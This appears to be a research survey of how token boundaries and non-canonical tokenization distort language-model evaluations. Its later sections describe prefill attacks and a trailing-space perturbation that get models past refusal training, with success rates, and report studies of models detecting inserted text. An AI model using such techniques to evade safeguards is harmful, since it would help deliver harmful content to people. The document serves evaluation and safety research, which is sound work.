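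The researchers let the model write only three tokens in each case, so their results do not show whether a longer answer would recover. They also did not measure whether a model refuses a request, deceives a user or reaches a different conclusion.

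## What non-canonical tokens inside a prefill do

Tokens anywhere in a prefill can cause problems, not only those at the end. A long prefill, such as an edited chain of thought, may contain words split in ways the tokenizer would never split them, and the model processes those pieces before it writes anything.

### How the odd tokens get there

If an evaluator types a prefill as one string and encodes it once, all its tokens are canonical. Non-canonical tokens appear when software works with token IDs directly.

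One cause of non-canonical tokens is joining pieces of text that the software encoded separately. Suppose a researcher keeps the token IDs of a model's reasoning up to a full stop, then appends a new paragraph that starts with a line break. Many tokenizers would have merged the full stop and the line break into one token, but the joined sequence keeps them separate. Training software for agents can also join pieces this way. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a system that keeps the original token IDs of the model's earlier turns and encodes only the new messages. Those joins are usually safe because special tokens separate the turns, but a join inside a turn lacks that protection.

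Researchers can also insert token IDs by hand, either to split a word or to copy what a model wrote. Models occasionally write non-canonical tokens, and copying the IDs preserves them. Saving the transcript as text loses them because re-encoding always returns the canonical split, as *T1* (2026) points out. The model then reads different tokens from the ones it wrote, even though the text is the same.

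The third cause is a forced boundary that the model has continued past, as when it writes "ld" after "Hello wor". In their paper on canonical encodings, Vieira and colleagues prove that every prefix of a canonical BPE sequence is itself canonical, so adding tokens can't make a non-canonical sequence canonical. Pretokenization rules that look ahead are again an exception.

### How well chat models read them

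Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks with the questions tokenized non-canonically. In the random condition, they split the canonical tokens into smaller ones at random. In the character-level condition, they made every character its own token. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Random tokenization | Character-level tokenization |
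|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The figures in the first row come from the best of the three models. OLMo 2 did much worse on some tests. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 85.4% to 36.4% with character-level tokens.

Performance generally fell as the pieces got smaller, so one or two split words in a prefill should usually harm performance far less than the splitting in these tests did. Non-canonical tokens can also help. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left. Grouping them from the right instead raised the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

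Models can read split words partly because they put them back together internally. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) reports that when models read text as single-character tokens, their internal states come to encode the missing whole-word tokens. When the researchers erased this information from the early layers onward, accuracy dropped substantially. Erasing it only in later layers made little difference, presumably because the model had already used it.

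Word recovery doesn't explain why some models lose less accuracy than others. On ARC-Easy, Llama 3.2 3B recovered about 70% of the original tokens but lost 36 points of accuracy, while Qwen 2.5 7B recovered about 54% and lost only 2 points.

### Base models copy the apparent misspellings

Base models, which have had no training on conversations, do much worse. Zheng and colleagues gave them questions split into single-character tokens, in a plain question-and-answer format, and one answer began "I aam glade tio hear". At best, 32% of the words they wrote were on a list of 10,000 common English words. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example conversations.

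Two further tests on Llama 3.1 8B suggest why. In one, the researchers asked each model to repeat a word written in non-canonical tokens. The base model recognised the word 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. In the other, they showed each model a misspelling in canonical tokens and the correct spelling in non-canonical tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, when guessing would give 50%.

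The base and chat models can both identify the intended word, but they can barely distinguish non-canonical tokens from a spelling mistake. A base model continues a text in the same style, including its mistakes. A chat model has learned to answer fluently even when the question is badly written.

Non-canonical tokens in a shared prefill can mislead researchers who compare a base model with its chat version to find out whether post-training introduced some behaviour. The base model may seem to lack the behaviour only because its output is garbled. Reading a few samples would reveal the garbling, and encoding the whole prefill canonically avoids it.

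Chat models may also be less robust to odd tokens in a prefill than these benchmarks suggest, because the benchmarks put the odd tokens in the user's turn. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama base model in several ways to see where the robustness came from. When they trained it on normal conversations in a chat template, 79% of the words in its answers were on the common-word list. The share was 7% when they removed the markers between instruction and response, and 18% when they kept the markers but trained the model to continue half-finished responses instead of answering instructions.

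The robustness therefore seems to depend on a model treating the non-canonical tokens as part of someone else's turn. A prefill is in the model's own turn, with no marker between it and the continuation, so even a chat model might copy its apparent misspellings. This is an inference, since the experiments did not put non-canonical tokens in a prefill.

### A small average can hide a large error

In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) measured the effect of individual splits, which benchmark averages don't show, on the base version of OLMo 2 7B. They took 20 sentences with 526 possible splits in total, split one token at a time into two, and recorded how the loss on a fixed continuation changed.

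The median split raised the loss by 0.11 nats, which makes the continuation about 10% less likely. About 39% of the splits lowered the loss. The worst split cut the word "river" after the "v" in a sentence about a river carving a canyon. It raised the loss by 4.02 nats, making the continuation about 56 times less likely. The worst tenth of the splits that raised the loss caused a third of the total increase.

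If a model gives the right answer a probability of 80%, a loss of 0.11 nats lowers it to about 72%, and the model still gets the item right. A loss of 4.02 nats lowers it to 1.4%. If 99 items in a test lose 0.11 nats each and one loses 4.02, the average loss is only 0.15 nats, yet the result for that one item is wrong. Items whose scores rise can hide more of the damage by offsetting those whose scores fall.

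Non-canonical tokens can also both hurt and help performance on whole tasks. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) tested an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B on programming problems in many random tokenizations. The model failed more often on average than with canonical prompts, but it also solved a few problems that it never solved in repeated samples from the canonical prompt.

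An evaluation with many different prefills may average out some of these errors. If every item uses the same prefill, every item also has the same token split, so a harmful split could shift the whole result in one direction.

It's hard to tell in advance which splits are harmful. Wolf and colleagues tried to predict the change in loss from features such as the word's frequency, its length and the position of the cut, but these features and the identity of the sentence together explained only 21% of the variation. Loss rose more in code than in prose, with a median increase of 0.29 nats for code and 0.13 for Wikipedia text.

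More splits raised the average loss in all 16 sentences that the researchers tested this way. In nine sentences, each further split added more loss than the one before. In four, each added less, and in three there was no clear trend.

Supervised fine-tuning changed which positions were sensitive in all three model families tested, so testing a base model doesn't show which splits are safe for its chat version. Retokenizing a request without changing its characters can also change whether a safety-trained model refuses it.

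### English is the easy case

Most of these experiments used English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Poulami Ghosh and Preethi Jyothi tested 27 languages on six tasks. Random tokenization lowered scores by an average of 9.9% for Gemma 3 12B, 11.4% for Qwen3 8B and 23.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, relative to each model's normal score. Scores tended to fall more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

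Splitting tokens also makes the input longer, which could itself lower accuracy. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated a multiple-choice science test using only non-canonical tokenizations within 5% of the canonical length. Accuracy still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic, so length can't be the whole explanation. In English it fell only from 88.0% to 87.9%, and in French it rose slightly. So an evaluator who finds a split harmless in English can't assume it is harmless in a translation of the prefill.

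Answer format does not reliably predict the risk. In this study, short answers generally degraded more than multiple-choice answers, but Zheng and colleagues found the opposite.

### Why models can read odd tokens but rarely write them

These results seem at first to conflict with the boundary results. Qwen 2.5 7B kept over 90% of its performance when every character was a separate token, but one badly placed boundary lowered every model's accuracy by at least 60 points in the repeat-after-me test.

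In the benchmark tests, the non-canonical tokens are in the input, and the model can answer correctly using only canonical tokens. When a prefill ends inside a token, however, the model can only continue correctly by writing a non-canonical sequence. Ordinary training teaches a model to avoid writing such sequences, but never penalises it for understanding them.

Wolf and colleagues prove two results that make this difference precise. The first concerns training on text whose tokenization varies at random, when the model has to predict that text. The model must then guess how each word will be split as well as which word comes next:

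lowest possible loss = uncertainty about the text + uncertainty about the split

With the toy vocabulary, "hugs" has three tokenizations. If the trainer picks one at random each time, even a perfect model does best by giving all three equal probability, which adds ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats to its loss on that word.

The second result covers training in which the prompt's tokenization varies but the answer's stays canonical. This variation doesn't change the lowest possible loss, because a random choice of split in the prompt carries no information about the answer. An ideal model would respond the same way to every tokenization of the prompt. Normal training uses only the canonical one, so it doesn't require the model to respond the same way to the others.

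The second result doesn't apply to a prefill that ends inside a word. Such a split carries information, since in ordinary text a " wor" token means "ld" doesn't come next.

Wolf and colleagues used the second result to design a method they call consistency training. They fine-tune a copy of a model so that its response to a randomly tokenized prompt matches the original model's response to the canonical prompt. The method needs no correct answers or safety labels. One version reduced OLMo 2 7B's median sensitivity to non-canonical tokens by 73% on instructions like those in training, and by 34% to 41% on prose, code and arithmetic.

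In Llama 3.2 3B, the same training method lowered accuracy on grade-school maths problems by 7.5 points, from 75.9%. A version that matches the model's internal states instead of its output lowered it by 2.4 points.

The trained models still wrote almost entirely canonical text, with fewer than one non-canonical token in a thousand. When the researchers randomly split tokens in the answers as well, up to 92% of output tokens were non-canonical. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) recommends random tokenization for fine-tuning in general, but these results suggest limiting it to the prompt.

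Consistency training probably wouldn't fix the boundary effect. It varies only the user's instruction and always starts the answer in a new turn, so it doesn't train the model to finish a split word.

A model's preference for canonical tokens also depends on its context. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a research agenda with preliminary results, reports that each non-canonical token in the context multiplies the odds that the next word is non-canonical by 1.9 to 3.2. When half the words in a prompt were non-canonical, models produced non-canonical tokens 8 to 17 times as often as normal. According to the agenda, however, other random changes to the context can have similar effects, perhaps because they make the model's predictions less certain in general.

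*Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) reports that once an OpenAI model translating from English to German had written a word in non-canonical tokens, it usually wrote that word the same way again. If the same happens with words in a prefill, a name that the evaluator's software has split could stay split throughout the model's answer.

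## Scoring fixed answers and continuations

When a test allows only a few answers, the evaluator can compare the probabilities the model assigns to them without having it write anything. Researchers have measured the boundary effect in such tests and found that moving a single space from the prompt to the answer can change which model ranks first.

### Letters and whole answers

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, illustrates the two common scoring methods with a school science question about what Earth's core is made of.

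In letter scoring, the prompt lists the options (A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma, D. quartz) and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token.

In whole-answer scoring, the prompt contains the question but doesn't list the candidate answers. The evaluator puts each candidate after "Answer:" in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens.

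Scoring answer letters and scoring whole answers can give very different results. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with whole answers. The much weaker Pythia 6.7B scored 26.6% with letters, close to guessing, and 44.6% with whole answers. Gu and colleagues therefore run both methods and keep the higher score.

### Where the space goes

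A space normally separates "Answer:" from the letter, and the evaluator can put it on either side of the boundary.

| Split | The prompt ends with | The evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|
| Space in the prompt | "Answer: " | "A" |
| Space in the answer | "Answer:" | " A" |

Llama 3.1 has separate tokens for a letter with and without a leading space. For example, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. Its tokenizer encodes "Answer: D" with token 423, so splitting the text into a prompt and an answer preserves the canonical tokens only if the space goes at the start of the answer rather than the end of the prompt.

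*Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that some researchers put the space before the answer in the prompt, while others put it in the answer. The team that created MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects, put it in the answer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023), a study of how models answer opinion surveys, put it in the prompt. Hugging Face's evaluation software Lighteval varies the placement by dataset.

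There is a reasonable argument for putting the space in the prompt. Each letter in the list of options usually starts a line, so it has no space before it, and scoring "A" rather than " A" makes the answer token match the one in the list. The researchers compared Llama 3.1's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. The list's "A" has a similarity of 1 to the answer token "A" and about 0.33 to "B", compared with about 0.60 to " A" and about 0.22 to " B". The answer letters are therefore easier to tell apart when the tokens match, which might be expected to help the model choose.

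### Fifteen models, two splits

All 15 models in *Mind the Gap* scored higher on MMLU with the canonical split, which puts the space in the answer. The gains ranged from 0.11 to 2.46 percentage points and were statistically significant for 13 of the models. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, rising from 61.47% to 63.93%.

These differences changed the ranking. With the space in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct came first with 82.31%, ahead of Qwen 2.5 72B with 81.93%. With the space in the answer, Qwen led with 83.24% to Llama's 82.60%.

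The researchers also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right. They grouped answers by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

error = sum over groups of (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The error fell for 12 of the 15 models when the space moved into the answer. Llama 3.1 8B's error fell from 2.58 to 0.50 percentage points, but Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's rose from 3.91 to 4.87.

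The accuracy results held on five other datasets: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA and TruthfulQA. Accuracy was higher with the space in the answer in 74 of the 75 combinations of model and dataset, and unchanged in the remaining one. The largest gain was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text reports this gain for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, but its full results show it for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 75.0% on TruthfulQA and only from 76.7% to 78.0% on HellaSwag.

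The table shows how much the split mattered for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with different prompts.

| Prompt | Space in the prompt | Space in the answer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.47% | 63.93% | 2.46 |
| Letters in brackets | 62.07% | 64.18% | 2.11 |
| Space before each listed letter | 61.89% | 63.25% | 1.36 |
| Options before the question | 44.52% | 48.02% | 3.50 |
| Five worked examples | 63.90% | 65.78% | 1.88 |
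| Chain of thought | 69.64% | 70.11% | 0.47 |
| Numbers instead of letters | 62.21% | 62.21% | 0 |

The number labels act as a control. Llama 3.1's tokenizer never merges a space with a digit, so "Answer: 1" always ends in a space token and a separate "1". Both splits give the model the same tokens, so the scores must be identical. The match confirms that nothing else differed between the two conditions, such as the wording of the prompt or the way the software read the probabilities.

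The worked examples used the same split as the final answer, so the prompt already contained five answers in the unusual format. This reduced the gain only slightly. Across six orderings of the options, accuracy varied by about one point with either split, less than the 1.5 to 2.5 points it changed when the space was moved. Moving the space into the answer raised accuracy by 4.3 points in Chinese and 3.7 points in Hindi.

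After a chain of thought, the accuracy gain was no longer statistically significant. By then the reasoning has usually reached an answer, so the correct letter is much more probable than the others and a small distortion rarely changes the choice. Calibration error still fell significantly, from 6.36 to 3.75 points. The model wrote this reasoning itself, so the result may not hold for reasoning that a researcher has edited.

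### Why accuracy falls so little

A loss of a few percentage points is small compared with the 60 or more lost in the repeat-after-me test. The difference is probably because letter scoring compares only the allowed letters, whereas in the repeat-after-me test the right token had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary.

Suppose a model gives " A" a probability of 60%, " B" 20%, and " C" and " D" 10% each. If a trailing space made every letter a thousand times less likely, the model would almost never write any of them. But the evaluator rescales the four probabilities to add up to 100%, which gives 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% again. The score changes only if the space suppresses some letters more than others.

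The rescaling also hides the problem from the evaluator. An ideal model would give all four letters a probability of 0 after a separate space token, leaving nothing to compare. A real model gives them small probabilities, which determine the ranking even though training did little to make them accurate. This may explain why both accuracy and calibration suffer.

The safety test from the two-letter example is also more useful when the evaluator compares a fixed set of answers. In open-ended generation, a continuation that passes the test can still be too likely, because the boundary rules out some competing continuations. For an ideal model, this raises the probability of every passing continuation by the same factor, which cancels when the evaluator compares them. So if every allowed answer passes, the boundary before the answers does not distort their relative odds.

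### Adjusting whole answers for length

Whole-answer scoring has the same boundary between prompt and answer, plus a problem with length. Each extra token multiplies the total by another probability below 1, so long answers tend to get low scores. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* describes four ways to score them. (EleutherAI is a research group that develops the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program for testing models.)

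| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Raw | Sum of the log-probabilities |
| Per token | Sum divided by the number of tokens |
| Per byte | Sum divided by the length of the text in bytes |
| Unconditional | Sum minus the answer's log-probability without the question |

The harness reports the raw and per-byte scores. It leaves out the per-token score because two models could give every string the same probability and still get different per-token scores if their tokenizers split the strings differently. Gu and colleagues consider this objection irrelevant, since the per-token score is only used to rank the answers of one model with one tokenizer.

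Dividing an answer's total log-probability by its number of tokens can raise its score when the answer is split oddly. Suppose an answer has two tokens and a total log-probability of −6, an average of −3. If a forced boundary splits it into three tokens with a total of −6.1, the average rises to about −2.03 even though the answer has become less likely.

The choice of adjustment can matter much more than the position of the space. On HellaSwag, Gu and colleagues measured Llama 3 8B's accuracy at 62.8% with raw scores and 81.8% with scores divided by the number of characters. But *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (2025) finds that both raw and length-adjusted scores are sensitive to superficial features of the answer choices.

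### Where the candidate ends

The end of a candidate answer creates another forced boundary. In the " natural language" example from Xu and colleagues, the tokens for " processin" had a probability of 0.0000135, against 0.788 for " processing". But any text that starts with " processing" also starts with " processin", so the shorter string can't be less likely. The score for " processin" is low because it leaves out every text in which the model writes the single token " processing".

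When a candidate is a complete word, evaluators often want its score to exclude longer tokens that begin with the same characters. For example, the score for " no" should not include the probability of " not" or " none". Problems are more likely when a candidate ends where the tokenizer would normally continue the token, such as between two Chinese words that share a token.

A final full stop may also distort scores. If the model would normally end an answer with a single token that combines a full stop and two line breaks, scoring the full stop alone leaves out that token's probability. This should matter little if every candidate ends with a full stop, but if only one does, it could be at a disadvantage. No published measurement isolates this effect.

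As with a prefill, the string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its coverings. Ordinary scoring counts only one covering, so its result can never be higher than the true probability. It misses coverings that run past the end of the string, as in " processing", and non-canonical splits of the string itself, which usually add very little.

Computing the whole sum directly takes a lot of computation. A string of n characters can be cut into pieces in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. That is 1,024 ways for " processing", which has 11 characters including the space, and about a trillion for a 41-character answer. Only cuts whose pieces are all in the vocabulary count, but the vocabulary contains many short pieces. The model also has to process different token sequences separately, because each token's probability depends on the exact tokens before it.

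### How evaluation software handles the boundary

Gu and colleagues end the prompt at "Answer:" and put the space in the answer. They also add a space before each letter in the list of options, so that it is the same token as the letter in the answer, without leaving a trailing space in the prompt. In *Mind the Gap*, adding these spaces to the list lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy slightly, from 63.93% to 63.25%.

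The harness follows the same rule for the space before the answer. lm-evaluation-harness' *LM Base Class*, its documentation for developers, tells them to put a space between words in the continuation, as in "hello" followed by " world". The source code printed there passes each prompt and answer to a function called _encode_pair. In an earlier release, that function works as follows for ordinary language models:

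1. Move any whitespace at the end of the prompt to the start of the answer.
2. Encode the prompt and answer together as one string.
3. Encode the prompt alone and count its tokens.
4. Skip that many tokens in the joint encoding and score the rest as the answer.

If a test author writes "Answer: " with a trailing space, the first step moves the space to the start of the answer, so the harness scores " A". This corrects the mistake that *Mind the Gap* measured.

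But the last step works only if the prompt's tokens stay the same when the answer follows. For example, the toy tokenizer encodes the prompt "h" and the answer "ugs" together as hug, s. The prompt alone has one token, so the function skips "hug" and treats "s" as the answer. The model then receives h, s, without the letters "ug". With the prompt "hu" and the answer "gs", the function skips both tokens and has nothing left to score.

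In standard English tests, the answer starts with a space, which keeps it from merging into one token with the colon at the end of the prompt. A merge is more likely when the answer continues a Chinese sentence or follows an opening bracket at the start of a line. An evaluator can detect one by encoding the prompt and answer together and checking that the result begins with the same tokens as the prompt encoded alone.

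According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, the harness normally inserts a space before the answer but omits it when it applies a chat template. With the template, the answer starts right after the marker that opens the model's turn, which is a safe boundary. However, the harness then scores "B" instead of " B", so results with and without the template come from different tokens.

A test author can also add a prefill after that marker. The documentation's example, "The answer is: ", ends with a space. In a scoring task, _encode_pair would move the space into the answer. If the model generates its answer instead, _encode_pair isn't used, so the space would stay at the end of the prefill unless other code removes it.

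### Tests of preferences and values

The measurements above come from questions with correct answers. Applying them to tests that ask a model to choose between two actions or values is an extrapolation. *Mind the Gap* did not repeat the 2023 opinion-survey study to see whether that study's results would change.

On a knowledge test, a bad token split lowers accuracy, which can alert the evaluator. A preference test has no correct answer, so a distorted result can look as plausible as an accurate one, and the evaluator has to check the tokens directly.

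If the two options are labelled A and B, a trailing space should lower the probability of both letters, and most of the effect should cancel when they are compared. The remaining effect matters most when the two probabilities are nearly equal. If the boundary shifts the log-odds by 0.5 nats towards A, an even split becomes 62% to 38%, and the evaluator may report a preference that the model doesn't have. The calibration results also suggest caution in reading such percentages as the strength of a preference.

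The distortion could be much larger if the prompt ends where the tokenizer would normally split the text for only one of the options. Suppose the allowed answers are "5" and "none", and the prompt ends with a space. Llama 3.1's tokenizer would put a separate space token before "5" anyway, but it would merge the space with "none". The boundary therefore lowers the probability of "none" only, and the model appears to favour "5".

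Evaluators often swap the order of two options and average the results. This can cancel a bias towards the letter A, because each option gets that letter once, but it would not cancel the bias against "none", which stays with the word in either position.

Adjusting for length can also distort scores on yes-or-no questions. In *OLMES*, Gu and colleagues note that dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of characters favours "yes" because it is longer than "no". With the leading space included, " yes" has four characters and " no" has three. If a model gives " no" a probability of 50% and " yes" 40%, the adjusted scores are −0.231 for " no" and −0.229 for " yes", so " yes" scores higher. Both answers are usually single tokens, and Gu and colleagues recommend comparing their raw probabilities.

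## Prefill attacks and misaligned-transcript tests

In a prefill attack, the model writes freely after the supplied opening, whereas a multiple-choice test compares a few fixed answers. The token boundary forced at the end of that opening can therefore change what the model writes. No published experiment isolates this effect in a prefill attack, but related experiments show that a single token at the start of an answer can determine whether a model refuses.

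### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the model, after the prefill, gives help that a grader judges harmful. A prefill attack tests whether a model can still refuse when the opening of its answer has been written for it, whereas in an ordinary safety test the model writes its own opening. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) uses prefills because ordinary tests had become too easy to show differences between the models it trained.

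Lukas Struppek, Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine ran the largest study, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. It covers 50 models from six providers and 23 kinds of prefill. The main test set has 179 harmful requests, and for each request they wrote five versions of each kind of prefill, for a total of 115. Two grading models scored each answer without access to the prefill. An attack counted as successful only if both rated the answer as strongly helpful to the harmful goal.

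The study reports two success rates. The best-strategy rate is the share of requests for which the kind of prefill most effective against a model worked in at least one of its five versions. Among the six large recent models that the researchers highlight, this rate was above 90% for four, 74% for GLM-4.7 and about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The any-attack rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 prefills worked. It was close to 100% for nearly all of these models and 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones.

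Some of this weakness is unrelated to prefills. The researchers also gave each model 115 attempts at every request without a prefill, and DeepSeek-R1 produced a harmful answer to 83% of the requests.

The any-attack rate, which counts a success if at least one of many attempts works, also hides boundary effects. Suppose each version of a prefill works 20% of the time, independently of the others, and a bad token boundary halves that to 10%. The chance that at least one of five versions works falls from 67% to 41%. With 115 versions, the chance is above 99.9% with or without the bad boundary. The any-attack rate can show that a model is vulnerable, but it is a poor measure of how a particular prefill affects the model.

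### Why the first free token matters

In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) describe a prefill attack as fixing the first k tokens of an answer, so that token k + 1 is the first one the model generates freely. The forced boundary lies directly before that token. Refusals tend to begin with a few stock words, and safety training often has most of its effect on these first tokens. A prefill occupies their positions, so the model's first chance to refuse comes at token k + 1.

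Yang, Zhao and Li also tracked signals of refusal and harmfulness inside several open models as they processed a prefill. Both signals weakened. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had dropped to its usual level for harmless requests, but the harmfulness signal was still above its usual level for such requests. The model may therefore have little tendency left to refuse at the boundary. If it is about equally likely to comply or refuse there, a modest shift in the next-token distribution could determine which it does.

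An answer's first tokens can also have large effects outside safety. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, raised a base model's accuracy on a maths test from 42% to 78% by fixing the first two tokens of its answers. The first is a single token made of a full stop and two line breaks, the kind of token that becomes unavailable when a prefill ends in a full stop.

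However, a distorted first free token need not determine the final grade. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model whose refusal rate fell from 100% to 3% under a prefill. Adding an internal harmfulness signal back over the first half of the response raised refusals to 42%, about as much as adding it over the whole response. Adding it only at the first token raised them to 9%. A model can also change course several words after the boundary.

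### Which way the boundary pushes

For an ideal model, the formula from the discussion of Bayes' rule gives the size of the bias. Dividing the formula for compliance by the formula for refusal cancels the term they share:

measured odds of compliance = true odds × (share of compliant continuations that pass the safety test) / (share of refusals that pass it)

Suppose a model given the text of a prefill would comply 60% of the time and refuse 40%, so the true odds of compliance are 1.5. The shares below are invented.

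| Natural continuation that the boundary suppresses | Compliance that passes | Refusals that pass | Measured compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| A list on a new line after a colon | 10% | 100% | 13% |
| A refusal in a new paragraph after a full stop | 100% | 10% | 94% |

In the second row, most compliant answers would start with a line break, which the tokenizer merges with the colon. A refusal would start on the same line, so the merge doesn't make it less likely. In the third row, the model would usually comply by continuing the paragraph and refuse by starting a new one, so the effect is reversed. The same model can therefore look much safer or much more dangerous than it is, depending on the last character of the prefill.

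The boundary can also suppress both compliance and refusal. Suppose 1% of continuations are neither, and the boundary removes 99% of the compliant continuations and 99% of the refusals. The continuations that are neither then make up about half of what remains. They could be broken words or text on another subject.

Broken text can raise or lower the measured attack success rate, depending on the grader. Struppek and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer is helpful, so broken text counts as a failure and makes the model look safer. A grader that only searches for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" counts the same text as a success.

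Real models may be less sensitive than the formula suggests. A model that can't easily start a new line after a colon might put its list on the same line, and the success rate would hardly change. Predicting the sign of the bias requires knowing how the model would naturally begin a compliant answer or a refusal, which of these openings merge with the end of the prefill, and how the grader treats broken text. Evaluators rarely know all of this in advance.

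This makes a single prefill string unreliable for comparing models with different tokenizers. Suppose two models would both comply 60% of the time after the same text ending in a colon. The first model's tokenizer always separates a colon from a line break, as GPT-2's does, while the second model's tokenizer merges them. With the shares in the table, the first model scores 60% and the second 13%, so the evaluator would report a large difference in safety between models that behave identically.

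### The closest experiments

In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) came closest to measuring the effect. They added a space at the end of the chat template, directly before the model's first token, and sent 100 harmful requests to each of several open models. The table shows the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase.

| Model | Normal template | Space added |
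|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

The researchers traced the effect to tokenization by encoding 10,000 samples of web text. A separate space token most often came before a number, because tokenizers usually merge a space with the word after it. None of the models began an answer with a number under the normal template, but many did once the space was added. An answer that begins with "1" tends to become a numbered list, while refusals usually begin with a word. This is consistent with the case where the boundary suppresses refusals.

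Llama 2 and Vicuna share a tokenizer but had opposite results. Llama 2 starts every answer with a space token under its normal template, so a word after that token is normal for it. To test this explanation, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna on 1,000 example answers. The attack succeeded 99% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 23% when each example answer began with a space.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the token boundary because the added space changes the text as well as the tokens. The grading also overstates the harm slightly. In a manual check of 80 answers, the researchers disagreed with the automatic grade on six, some of which were gibberish or code. They found more gibberish when they added other characters instead of a space.

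Studies that vary the length of a prefill change its wording and its token boundary at the same time. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024), the attack success rate for Llama 2 7B was 0.8% with two prefilled tokens, 38.3% with four and 29.6% with eight. The drop between four and eight tokens would not be expected if a longer agreement simply made refusal harder. Either a worse boundary or the extra words could explain it.

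*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) also cuts by token count, using the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant target answer. If those tokens come from the tested model's own tokenizer, the target answer normally passes the safety test at every cut. An ideal model would then give that exact answer at least its true probability, so any bias would favour the target answer. But five tokens cover different amounts of text in different tokenizers, so comparisons between models are uneven in another way.

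Other studies vary how the prefill ends but don't report the effect. *INSEP* (2026) tests two forms of prefill, one of which ends in a colon and a line break, but gives only their average. The example openings that Struppek and colleagues print end in full stops, colons, ordinary words or code. Openings that merely agreed to help succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.1% for those that also named the request. Wording clearly has a large effect, so comparing these openings can't show how much their endings matter.

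None of these studies directly compares ordinary sampling with the string-level probabilities for the same prefill. The attacks that Wolf and colleagues describe change only the tokens of a harmful request, but those tokens are in the user's turn, not at the end of a prefill.

### When a model notices the prefill

An unusual boundary might also affect a test by revealing that someone has tampered with the answer. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied whether models can tell inserted text from their own. They measured two things:

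- **Detection** means that the model correctly identifies tampered output when asked about it.
- **Resistance** means that its continuation moves away from the prefill's position and back towards its usual answer, whether or not it mentions tampering.

The researchers used harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept only those that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier turn. The text inserted into the reasoning or the start of the answer stopped mid-sentence.

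When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the insertions in its reasoning, 35% of those at the start of its answer and 9% of the invented earlier turns. It never flagged an untampered transcript. The question allowed only a one-line answer; with more favourable questioning, the model detected about 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

Detection and resistance often did not occur together. Opus 4.5 resisted 49% of the insertions in its reasoning, sometimes without identifying them as foreign. On questions about ethics and power-seeking, resistance rose to 87%, but detection accuracy fell from 67% to 53% (guessing would give 50%). A model that returns to its usual answer has therefore not necessarily noticed the prefill.

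Formatting errors can affect detection. Inspect, the evaluation software, had added tags to saved messages from GPT-5.2. The tags didn't appear in the transcript viewer, but Opus 4.5 received them and sometimes cited them as evidence that it had not written the messages. The tags raised its attribution rate from 10% to 34% on chat logs but lowered it from 51% to 43% on software tasks.

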